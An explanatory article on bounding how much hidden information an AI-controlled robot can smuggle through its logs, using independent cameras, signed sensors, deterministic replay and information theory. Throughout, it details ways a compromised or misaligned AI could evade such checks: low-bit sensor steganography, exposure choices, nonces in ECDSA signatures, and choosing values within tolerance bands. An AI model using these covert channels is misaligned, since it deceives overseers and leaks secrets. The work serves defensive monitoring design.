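# Cross-checking robot logs against independent sensors and deterministic replay

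## What a robot sends out and what could be hidden in it

Cross-checking a robot log means comparing the data a robot sends out about itself with other equipment's records of the same events. The log contains sensor readings, joint positions, commands, events and their times. The independent record, such as ceiling camera footage, comes from equipment that the AI running the robot cannot write to, switch off or reconfigure. A trusted system, the checker, compares the two. It can also use deterministic replay, which means rerunning the robot's program on recorded inputs so that it gives the same outputs.

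Cross-checking is meant to limit how much hidden information the robot can pass to whoever reads its log. If the checker can work out a number in the log without relying on the robot, the robot had no choice about that number and could not have used it to hide a message. The robot can hide messages only in the residual, the part of the log that the checker cannot reproduce. The checker therefore subtracts what other equipment recorded and deals only with the residual, instead of searching the log for messages. A robot can also signal by the way it moves, and an accurate log will include that signal, but that is a separate problem.

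### Why an isolated robot still has to report

An operator who fears leaks can remove a robot's radio and internet connection, but removing the log is harder because several people outside have good reasons to want it.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the robot equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, and its list of fields gives a fair idea of what a log can contain. Each record has a date and time, plus the reading of the robot's own clock in case it differs from the recorder's. For each actuator (a motor or other moving part), the log records the position the controller demanded and the position the actuator reached. Other fields hold the battery level, readings from touch, infrared, acceleration and temperature sensors, sound clips, camera frames, and a code for each decision with the reason as free text.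 Manufacturers may add more fields. Some of these fields are much easier to check than others. A separate camera can confirm roughly where an arm was, but nothing in the room shows which words the software should have used to explain a decision.

Commercial robots already send out data of this kind. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, captured ten minutes of traffic from a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to remote servers. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes with the torque and temperature of every joint, its orientation, battery cell state, processor load and a list of the software services switched on. Those reports alone average about 120 bits a second, or 1.3 megabytes a day.

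Technicians use such data to find faults. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a black box that listens to a robot's data traffic and stores it for diagnosing failures. The box has its own power supply and does not influence the robot. Accident investigators depend on the data even more. Winfield and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to establish what happened in an accident without it. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of history, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* imagines a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can tell whether the sensors,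 the training data or the AI system was at fault.

The law is beginning to require some of this. The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Machines with self-evolving behaviour must then be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software. That data must be kept for a year, and a log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the rules, so neither requirement involves live transmission. The rule for autonomous mobile machines is stricter. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and the machine must be unable to operate while the function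 is inactive, so a robot under this rule has to transmit while it works. The details may still change. In May 2026 lawmakers took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, and Social Europe reports that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

### Why inspecting the log is not enough

A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. Steganography hides a message inside data that looks ordinary. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) adds that steganography also hides the presence of the message, which encryption alone does not do. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) uses the term "confinement problem" for the task of stopping a program from passing its customer's data to anyone else. One leak it lists is through the bill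 for the program's services, which the program's owner has to receive. A robot log could leak data in the same way, and it has more room for hidden data because it is much longer than a bill.

The standard picture of this situation is the "prisoners' problem", which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984 and *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamshöft, 2025) retells. Two prisoners in separate cells may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence at the first sign of a plot. They have to plan their escape in letters that look harmless, using a secret key they agreed on before their arrest. With a robot, the software and the person reading the log correspond to the two prisoners.

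A hidden message is hard for the warden to detect because encryption turns it into bits that look random to anyone without the key. The last digits of a sensor reading also look nearly random, because of electrical noise and small vibrations. If encrypted bits replace that noise, a warden who inspects the digits sees about what he would see without a hidden message.

Lamshöft measured how well this works by hiding encrypted data in the normal noise of two sensors, using recorded values from an experimental water treatment plant. The water-level sensor carried up to about 4.3 bits of hidden data a second, or 46 kilobytes a day. Two automatic detectors had detection rates above 80% when nearly every value held hidden data, but the rates fell to 42.3% and 40.6% when only every third value did. Both detectors were trained on this particular way of hiding data, so an inspector who does not know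 the method in advance should expect to do worse.

In theory, a hidden message can be impossible for an inspector to detect. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) gives two standards of security. Let $P_c$ be the probability distribution of the ordinary data and $P_s$ that of the data with a message inside. Hiding is perfectly secure if $D_{KL}(P_c \| P_s) = 0$. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, in which case no inspection of the data can detect the message. Hiding is computationally secure, a slightly weaker standard, if no detector with a feasible running time can beat guesswork by more than a negligible margin. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) states that current schemes can already guarantee computational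 security for text from language models. Those schemes use the exact probabilities that a language model supplies for its own text, whereas the probabilities of a robot's sensor noise have to be estimated. Hidden messages may therefore be somewhat easier to detect in a sensor log, but it would be unwise to base a defence on that.

Data can also pass a careful filter for meaning and still carry what the filter was meant to stop. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers rigorously removed any reference to the trait, but a "student" model trained on the numbers still acquired it. This happened only when teacher and student had the same base model or behaviourally matched ones, and nobody had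 deliberately encoded anything, so the result does not apply directly to a robot writing to a human accomplice.

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, finds the same gap in the defences around software agents that send messages. Lists of permitted destinations and scanners for forbidden content both let through an ordinary-looking message that carries hidden data to a permitted address. Metere also points out that no defence can eliminate the leak entirely, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending or not sending. The practical aim is then to keep the rate of leakage low, which Lampson had already proposed as a less demanding alternative for a customer willing to accept some leakage.

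A low rate is attainable because predictable text leaves little room for a hidden message, which Pang and Bai describe as a weakness from the hider's side. A log may be hard to predict on its own, but it is much easier to predict for someone who also has the camera footage.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures, in bits, how much information could be hidden in what a robot sends out. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

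Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state an outcome. For a quantity $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, the formula is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to predict. A good compression program could store a long run of them in about 47 bits per hundred tosses. A thermometer that is equally likely to show any of 64 readings has an entropy of 6 bits per reading.

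Conditional entropy is the average number of bits still needed to specify one thing once another is known. Suppose the thermometer reads $Y$ and a second thermometer beside it reads $R$. The two do not agree perfectly, and knowing $R$ always leaves four neighbouring, equally likely values of $Y$. Choosing among four takes 2 bits, so $H(Y|R) = 2$.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. It is the difference between the two quantities just calculated, $I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|R)$, which here is 6 minus 2, or 4 bits. It is the same in both directions, so the first thermometer also reveals 4 bits about the second. Mutual information need not be a whole number. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (Hélouët and Roumy, 2011) gives an example with a pack of five cards: the king and ace of spades, and the king, ace and queen of hearts. Drawing one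 at random gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, and learning the suit lowers this to 1.35 bits on average. The suit also reveals a little about the rank, because a spade cannot be the queen. The mutual information between suit and rank is 0.17 bits.

Suppose somebody controls the first thermometer's display and uses it to send a secret $S$. The amount that gets through is $I(S;Y)$, the mutual information between the secret and the reading. Anyone holding the second thermometer would notice a reading outside the four plausible ones, but the sender can choose freely among those four and so pass up to 2 bits per reading to an accomplice who also knows $R$. The sender can't control the other 4 bits. Likewise, the limit for a whole robot log is the conditional entropy of the log given the independent record.

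### An invented robot, and the threat it poses

The calculations from here on use an invented example, a six-jointed robot arm working in a closed hall. The arm logs the angle of each joint 100 times a second as a 20-bit number, in steps of 0.001 degree. Twenty bits allow 1,048,576 values, enough for nearly three full turns of a joint. The log grows by 6 × 100 × 20 = 12,000 bits a second, or about 130 megabytes a day. Ceiling cameras film the arm, and a sealed input recorder stores everything that reaches the robot's computer from outside.

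The threat is that the robot's software may use the log to pass a secret, such as a password or a plan of the hall, to someone who reads it. The reason does not affect the calculation. An outsider may have tampered with the software, or the AI may have acquired an aim that its developers never intended. The software and the reader may share a code set up in advance, which Hélouët and Roumy describe as a usual assumption in work on covert channels. The software also has the details of how the checker works and can write any numbers into the log at any time, but it cannot alter the cameras, the input recorder or the checker. Metere similarly assumes that the agent is already compromised and the monitor is not.

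If nobody checked anything, the software could replace every angle with encrypted text and send the full 12,000 bits a second. Anyone who plotted the angles would notice, since the arm would appear to leap about at random a hundred times a second. Changing only the lowest bit of each reading is much harder to notice. It moves the reported angle by 0.001 degree, which at the end of an arm one metre long is about 17 micrometres, too little for an ordinary ceiling camera to resolve. With 600 readings a second, this would send 600 bits a second, or 6.5 megabytes a day. Hélouët and Roumy note that a channel can carry less than one bit per use, so a patient sender could hide much less in each reading. A hundredth of a bit per reading still adds up to 6 bits a second, about 65 kilobytes a day.

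## What makes a record independent of the robot's AI

A ceiling camera helps the checker because its footage depends on what the robot does. The AI therefore influences the record every time it moves the arm, so independence cannot mean having no influence at all. It means that the AI can affect the record only through physical events in the hall. Let $A$ stand for everything the AI chooses, $E$ for the physical events and $R$ for the record. The requirement is then

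$$I(A;R\,|\,E) = 0.$$

Someone who knows exactly what happened in the hall ($E$) learns nothing more about the AI's choices from the record. The AI could still send signals through the arm's movements, since movement is part of $E$.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real building, so an engineer has to check four practical conditions instead:

- The AI cannot write to the record.
- The AI cannot choose what the equipment captures or drops.
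- The equipment shares no firmware, clock or calibration with the robot.
- The recorder fixes the record before anyone compares it with the log.

Writing to a record includes deleting and overwriting its entries. Choosing which readings enter the record is a separate power, because an AI that cannot alter any data can still send messages by selecting among genuine readings. If a sensor takes eight readings and the AI chooses which one to pass on, that choice can carry up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

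A shared part can compromise the record in two ways. If the AI can alter the part, it can indirectly write to the record. If the part is faulty, the log and the record will contain the same error, and the checker will mistake the match for confirmation. Shared parts can include firmware (the software built into a device), clocks and calibration, which is the easiest to overlook. A camera system needs to know where each camera is relative to the arm to turn pixels into joint angles. A common way to find out is to move the arm through a series of poses and match the images to the angles the robot reports. If the robot's software reports wrong angles during that session, the camera system's measurements will repeat the error from then on. Surveying the camera positions with separate instruments avoids the problem.

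The last condition guards against well-meant corrections as well as tampering. Suppose the footage and the log disagree by half a degree, and a technician adjusts the camera software until they match. The record now contains information taken from the log, so it can no longer be used to check the log. To prevent this, the recorder can send the checker a hash of each second of footage as soon as it ends. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If anyone changes the footage later, its hash will no longer match the one the checker received.

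### Four installations

A ceiling camera with its own power supply and network comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The robot has no connection to it, and it films at a fixed rate by its own clock. Its weak point is that the robot's arm can turn so that the upper part hides the wrist. While the wrist is hidden, the camera records nothing about its joints. This does not violate the formula, since hiding the wrist is itself a physical event, but it leaves the checker with less to compare. A second camera on the opposite wall helps, but whenever no camera can see a joint, the checker has to treat that part of the log as unchecked.

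A sensor bolted to the robot can be nearly as good if it has its own chip that signs each reading, so that nobody can alter the reading unnoticed. The usual weakness is that the readings leave through the robot's main computer, where software cannot forge them but can discard them. If the sensor includes a running number in the signed data, a jump from reading 4,817 to reading 4,819 exposes the loss. The robot must also be unable to restart the sensor, slow it down or cut its power. If the sensor sends numbered readings at a fixed rate over its own cable, the AI cannot control which readings are sent or when.

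A camera whose exposure the robot can set meets the condition about writing but not the one about choosing. With 16 exposure settings and 30 frames a second, the AI could encode up to 4 × 30 = 120 bits a second in the brightness of the footage, which matters if the footage also leaves the hall. It could also overexpose the frames until the arm is no longer visible, so that at moments of its choosing it could write log entries the checker couldn't compare with the footage. Locking the exposure, or letting only the recorder adjust it, solves both problems.

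If the robot and the camera recorder share a clock, the checker can miss an error in that clock. Suppose both take the time from one server, whose clock is 50 milliseconds fast. A joint turning at 90 degrees a second moves 4.5 degrees in that time, which is 4,500 of the steps in which the invented arm logs its angles. If only the robot used the faulty clock, the checker would find a disagreement of 4.5 degrees. Since both use it, the checker finds perfect agreement even though the times are wrong. This would mislead an accident investigator, but it gives the AI no room for a message unless the AI can adjust the server. In that case, the AI controls the times in both the log and the record, so the record no longer limits the times the log can give.

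### What a signed sensor proves

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The sensor chip generates both keys at the factory and keeps the private one. The manufacturer copies the public key and certifies that it belongs to that chip. When the sensor takes a reading, it turns light or voltage into numbers, computes a hash of them, and calculates the signature from the hash and the private key. The data and the signature can then pass through any equipment, including a computer the AI controls. The checker computes the hash of the data it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if even one bit has changed on the way.

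What a signature proves depends heavily on where the signing happens, as Nikon discovered in September 2025. Its Z6 III camera signed pictures under C2PA, an open standard for tracing where an image came from. The photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine signed and unsigned photos into one authenticated file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September without describing the fault. Horshack also got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension did not prevent such forgeries, because it only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity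 certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation protects only checkers that look up which certificates are still valid, and heise online's *Photo news* found that other checking sites still accepted the forged images.

The camera signed whatever its software had put together, so nobody had to break the mathematics of the signature. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes an older, cruder failure, in which the security firm ElcomSoft extracted private keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and compromised their whole image authentication system.

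Signing data inside the sensor means that much less software handles the data before it is signed. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes placing a signing chip directly after the converter that turns the sensor's analogue signal into numbers. In *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026) report a prototype recording device that signs data inside the sensor chip. According to Swissinfo's *Zurich scientists develop chip to help combat deepfakes*, the technology can be built into any type of sensor, and forging data would require physically attacking the chip.

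A commercial version exists for photographs. Apple (2026) added a mode to the iPhone 18 Pro in which the main camera's sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture and its firmware cannot modify them. According to Husain and Nguyen's *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026), the sensor signs the pixels with a key for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and a separate security processor in the phone then signs the result together with some camera settings. Apple records at the factory which sensor belongs to which phone. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, this is to stop someone from removing a genuine sensor and using it elsewhere for fake photos.

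The design also avoids relying on the phone's clock. The phone collects a signed time stamp from the company's server about every 15 minutes and requests another after the photo, which proves that the capture fell between the two. That window may be narrow enough for a news photograph, but the invented arm logs 90,000 readings per joint in 15 minutes. A signed sensor would need its own trustworthy clock to check the times in the arm's log.

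None of these signatures proves that the scene was real. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports software developers' objection that a user can photograph a screen. Sony addresses this by also recording depth, so that a flat picture does not pass for a real space, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. A signed camera on a robot's wrist has the same weakness, because the AI can point it at a display. A fixed ceiling camera is harder to fool, because the robot would have to hold the display up to it in view of the other cameras.

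A signature also does not prove that the recording equipment does only what it should. Some devices sign a statement of which program they are running, which is called attestation. Husain and Nguyen built two test servers whose programs were both on an approved list, and sent 27 photographs to each. Both servers passed the same checks and returned identical files, but one had secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the image almost perfectly. A recorder in the hall can attest to its firmware version, but that is useful only if someone the operator trusts has inspected that version.

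Arms-control inspectors make the same distinction. In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) separates confidence that the equipment reports accurately from assurance that the data came from that equipment, in the designated time window, and was not altered afterwards. A valid signature with a reliable time stamp provides the assurance about the data, but confidence in the equipment has to come from examining it.

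### Hidden bits in the signature itself

A signature adds numbers to the data, and those numbers can hide a message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of such hidden messages to 1978. The United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo's answer would need a signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), each silo would have held a sealed unit with a missile detector and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that the module could hide extra information in the answers. The earliest versions of the trick carried only a couple of bits, but ten bits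 are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributes to its cost.

The problem grew out of earlier work on verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which an inspecting country would place instruments on a host country's territory. The inspector feared false readings, so it wanted the data signed. The host feared that the instruments would report more than the treaty allowed, so it wanted to read every message before it left. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron describe the same two concerns for instruments that check declarations about nuclear material. An operator has both concerns about a single robot, whose log should be true and contain no other information.

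Letting the host read the messages turned out not to be enough. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why with a signature method that ElGamal had recently published. It uses a large prime number $p$ and a base $\omega$, which are both public. The signer has a private key $u$ and publishes $k = \omega^u \bmod p$. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$ and calculates two numbers $x$ and $y$ that satisfy

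$$x = \omega^r \bmod p, \qquad m \equiv ux + ry \pmod{p-1}.$$

The pair $(x, y)$ is the signature. Anyone can check it by testing whether

$$k^x x^y \equiv \omega^m \pmod p.$$

The test does not use the random number $r$, and every permitted value of $r$ gives a valid signature. Because $r$ must be unpredictable, an encrypted message can replace it unnoticed, as it can replace sensor noise. A reader who also has the private key can work out $r$, while the host sees only a correct signature on the agreed message. If $p$ is $\ell$ bits long, the signed message has $3\ell$ bits, of which $\ell$ carry the message, $\ell$ protect it against forgery, and $\ell$ can carry hidden data.

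ECDSA also needs a fresh random number for each signature, about 256 bits long with the type of key in the iPhone sensor. If the invented arm's software signed each of its 100 sets of readings a second, the signatures could carry about 25,600 hidden bits a second, more than twice the 12,000 bits a second of the log they protect. Signing once a minute would reduce the rate to about 4 bits a second. The danger is greatest when the robot's own software does the signing, because the AI could then choose the random number. If a sealed sensor chip signs instead, only the chip's designer could exploit it.

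The remedy is a signature method that leaves the signer no free choice. With some methods, including RSA with fixed padding and the newer BLS, each message and key has only one valid signature, so the signature adds no information beyond the message and public key. However, a trustworthy party has to generate or check the key. In Simmons's simplest example, a doctored key allows two different encrypted texts to decrypt to the same message, and the choice between them carries one bit.

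A less reliable fix is to keep a method such as ECDSA but derive the random number from the message and the private key by a fixed rule. An honest signer then cannot choose the number, but a checker without the private key cannot tell whether the signer followed the rule. More simply, for a robot log, a trusted gateway can check the signatures inside the hall and remove them before the log leaves.

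Treaty designers still favored signatures despite these dangers. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends authenticating the data at all critical monitoring stations. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes how to link two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part of the system it contributed.

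### Recording all the traffic of an AI cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies that principle to data centres. In its scenario, an operator wants to prove to an auditor that a cluster of AI chips has run no undeclared work. The auditor does not trust the operator's equipment, and the operator does not trust the auditor's, which could leak trade secrets. The paper's solution is a gateway through which every cable between the cluster and the outside world must pass.

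The sender of a network packet can choose the values of some header fields, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers, and could hide data in them. The gateway overwrites these values with random ones that neither the operator nor the auditor controls. For each value, the operator's device and the auditor's device both commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two numbers. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals in their timing.

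A processor that the auditor trusts then hashes the packets' contents and sends the auditor only the hashes. The light carrying the hashes through the fibre passes through a passive splitter, a piece of glass that gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes reach the auditor. The splitter runs no software, so neither party has to trust the other's programming. The hash processor could still leak information by varying when it sends each hash, so the operator runs a separate stage that evens out the timing, and the auditor monitors that stage through another splitter.

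The operator has to store the original data. The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which goes to a separate facility for replay so that the auditor never sees it directly. Checking a random sample keeps the work manageable. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues list the covert channels that they expect to remain. The largest by far is in the text that the AI models produce, because replaying a model does not reproduce its output exactly. They estimate a leak of 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the attacker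 controls all the output.

Some timing signals also survive. If packets are held for 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, the number released in each interval could carry about 19 bits, and the order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Fixing the order and the number of packets per connection would leave only the opening and closing of connections as a signal. The operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in where each answer breaks off. At a normal rate of about 96 failures a day and some 13 bits per failure, this would carry roughly a kilobit a day.

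These estimates all assume that data can leave only through the gateway. Data could also escape through radio emissions, signals on the power line or even heat, and the design relies on physical monitoring to catch those. The team has not tested the whole design in hardware, though others have built similar components, such as devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

An operator who owns both the robot and the hall does not need the arrangements for mutual distrust, although a factory and an outside regulator might. Hashing is useful in either case, because a tap on the robot's outgoing cable could hash the log as it leaves and make later changes detectable. But the tap could not verify the logged values without a second measurement of the same quantities. Cankaya and colleagues exclude diagnostic data such as chip temperatures for this reason and rely instead on rules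 limiting how much of it may be sent out. Most of a robot log is data of this kind.

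## The limit on hidden data once the record is known

Write $S$ for the secret, $Y$ for the robot log and $R$ for the independent record. The number of bits that the log reveals about the secret has an upper limit:

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;R) + H(Y|R).$$

The record's share, $I(S;R)$, is how much the record itself reveals about the secret. The log's share, $H(Y|R)$, is the average number of bits needed to state the log to someone who already has the record.

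### Deriving the limit

Suppose the reader of the log also gets the record. Extra data cannot reduce what the reader learns, so

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;Y,R).$$

The reader can study the record first and then see what the log adds, which splits the total into two parts:

$$I(S;Y,R) = I(S;R) + I(S;Y|R).$$

What the log adds is the uncertainty about the log before the reader learns the secret, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

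$$I(S;Y|R) = H(Y|R) - H(Y|R,S).$$

The remaining uncertainty, $H(Y|R,S)$, cannot be negative, so leaving it out cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Therefore $I(S;Y|R) \le H(Y|R)$, and combining the lines gives the limit.

The derivation starts with the record already known to the reader, so the limit also applies to an accomplice who has access to the footage. The limit is often higher than the amount of the secret that actually gets through. If some genuine sensor noise remains in the log, $H(Y|R,S)$ is above zero and less of the secret gets through.

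The two thermometers from the first section illustrate both shares. Someone who controlled only the display could send 2 bits per reading. If they also controlled the heating, they could choose the temperature, which both thermometers would register, and the display could then carry all 6 bits.

A key that the software and its accomplice agreed on beforehand changes the calculation slightly. With $K$ for the key, the same steps give

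$$I(S;Y|K) \le I(S;R|K) + H(Y|R,K),$$

and $H(Y|R,K)$ is never larger than $H(Y|R)$, so a key cannot enlarge the log's share. It can disguise the record's share, though. If the arm's movements carry an encrypted message, $I(S;R)$ may be zero while $I(S;R|K)$ is large. An operator has to estimate the record's share as the accomplice would see it.

### What the record gives away

The record can also carry part of a message, including any signal in the robot's movements. The common summary, "only the part of the log that nobody can reproduce has room for a message", leaves this out. Even if the log and the record agree perfectly, so that $H(Y|R) = 0$, the robot can still send a message by raising its arm for a one and lowering it for a zero.

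Even a log with no hidden data can leak information about the robot's surroundings. If the arm has to reach around a pillar, its true joint angles reveal roughly where the pillar stands, which is part of the hall's floor plan. By contrast, a password has no effect on the arm unless the software makes the arm move according to it.

The inequality holds for any record, even one that the AI wrote, but independence matters because the checker does not measure the record's share. If the AI could write to the record, it could put the same message in the record and the log. The log's share would drop to zero and the checker would report perfect agreement, while the whole message passed through the record. With an independent record, the secret can reach $R$ only through the physical events $E$ in the hall, so the record's share is no larger than what those events reveal, $I(S;R) \le I(S;E)$. How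 much a moving arm can reveal is a separate calculation. The rest of this section deals with the log's share.

### Why honest noise does not limit a dishonest robot

A dishonest robot could hide more data than the $H(Y|R)$ measured on an honest robot. Entropy depends on how often each log occurs, and a dishonest robot can choose how often it produces each one.

Suppose a thermometer has four plausible readings. Without tampering, it shows the most likely one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so the reading's conditional entropy is 1.36 bits. Someone who controls the display can show all four equally often and send 2 bits. Hélouët and Roumy allow for this by defining a channel's capacity as the most mutual information per use that any choice of input probabilities can achieve.

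What does limit a dishonest robot is the accepted set, which contains all the logs that the checker would pass given one particular record. Write $A(r)$ for the accepted set when the record is $r$, and $|A(r)|$ for the number of logs in it. A choice among $N$ possibilities has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. Averaging over the records gives

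$$H(Y|R) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 |A(R)|\right],$$

and the limit for a robot that never sends a log outside the accepted set becomes

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 |A(R)|\right].$$

In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) prove a general version of this result. They call the data that a detector lets through the "permissible set". If the detector tests each item separately and nothing distorts the data in transit, the capacity is exactly the logarithm of the number of values the detector permits per item. A sender who knows how the detector works can therefore reach this limit, and under the threat assumed here, the robot's software has that knowledge.

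One example shows that a crude test barely limits hidden data. A detector rejects a string of zeros and ones if more than half of its digits are ones. For strings of odd length, this rejects exactly half of all possible strings. But a string of 1,001 digits can still carry 1,000 bits, because halving the number of accepted strings removes only one bit in total. To reduce the rate of hidden data much, a checker has to narrow the sender's options at every reading.

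If a second test examines the same data as the first, the log must lie in both accepted sets, so the capacity cannot exceed the smaller of the capacities that the two tests would allow alone. Harmsen and Pearlman describe an arrangement where this fails. One detector rejects signals with a positive average and the other rejects signals with a negative average, so together they should stop almost everything. But if a device between them reverses the sign, a signal can pass both. An operator with two checkers should therefore run both on the exact data that leaves the hall.

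*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same limit to servers that run language models. Their checker computes which tokens an honest server could have produced at each position. If three tokens are acceptable at a position, the server can hide at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits there, and the limit for a whole answer is the sum over its positions. For one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the traffic's information remained available for hidden data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

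### The limit for the invented arm

Suppose very good ceiling cameras measure every joint angle 100 times a second, and the difference between an honest log and the record follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005 degree. This is about 0.09 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. The checker raises an alarm when a logged value falls outside a tolerance band of plus or minus 0.015 degree, or three standard deviations, around the record.

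With logging steps of 0.001 degree, the band contains 15 steps on each side of the recorded value and the value itself, or 31 possible readings, and $\log_2 31 = 4.95$ bits. For honest noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and logging step $\Delta$, the entropy is approximately

$$H \approx \log_2\!\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}{\Delta}\right) = \log_2(5 \times 4.13) = 4.37 \text{ bits},$$

the same as for a free choice among about 21 equally likely values. With 600 readings a second, the rates are as follows.

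| Case | Bits per reading | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 12,000 |
| Any reading within the tolerance band | 4.95 | 2,970 |
| Honest noise | 4.37 | 2,620 |

Cross-checking removes about three quarters of the room for hidden data, which still leaves 32 megabytes a day. It does not stop someone from hiding data in the lowest bit of each reading, because that change stays well inside the band. The limit falls by about one bit per reading, or 600 bits a second, each time the operator halves the width of the band.

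The band also causes false alarms, because three standard deviations do not cover the whole bell curve and between one and two genuine readings a second fall outside it. The checker could move each stray reading to the nearest edge of the band before the log leaves. That keeps the number of possible values at 31 but removes outliers that might have helped a technician spot a fault, so the operator would want to keep the original log inside the hall. The checker could instead pass up to ten stray readings a second unchanged. False alarms would then be rare, but the limit on hidden data would rise by about 220 bits a second, because the software could choose which readings to push outside the band and what values to give them.

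The figure for honest noise assumes that errors are independent over time. Real errors often drift slowly, for example as a joint warms up. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the honest entropy falls to about 2.7 bits a reading, or 1,600 bits a second. A band that tests each reading separately still accepts 31 values, so the limit for a dishonest robot stays at 2,970 bits a second. An operator who quoted the honest entropy as the limit would understate it by almost half.

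### What a perfect statistical test can achieve

The checker would soon detect a robot that used all 31 values equally often. Differences in an honest log cluster near zero, so a histogram of this robot's differences over a few thousand readings would be flat instead of bell-shaped. The checker can therefore test long stretches of the log as well as single readings.

Harmsen and Pearlman calculate how much data a sender can still hide when a detector passes only data whose histogram exactly matches the honest source's. The sender can still choose the order of the values. For example, four errors of −1, 0, 0 and +1 steps have 12 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 3.6 bits without changing the histogram. As the data gets longer, the capacity approaches the entropy of the honest source. For the arm with independent errors, even this test would lower the limit only from 2,970 to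 2,620 bits a second.

A test that also looked for patterns in the order of the items would not catch a sender who reproduced those patterns. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents a scheme that leaves the probabilities of the data exactly unchanged, while the number of hidden bits per item approaches the entropy of the honest data. The scheme works for any source in which each item depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the sender does not need to know the probabilities in advance. An operator therefore can't assume that a robot with only a rough model of its own sensor noise will leave detectable traces.

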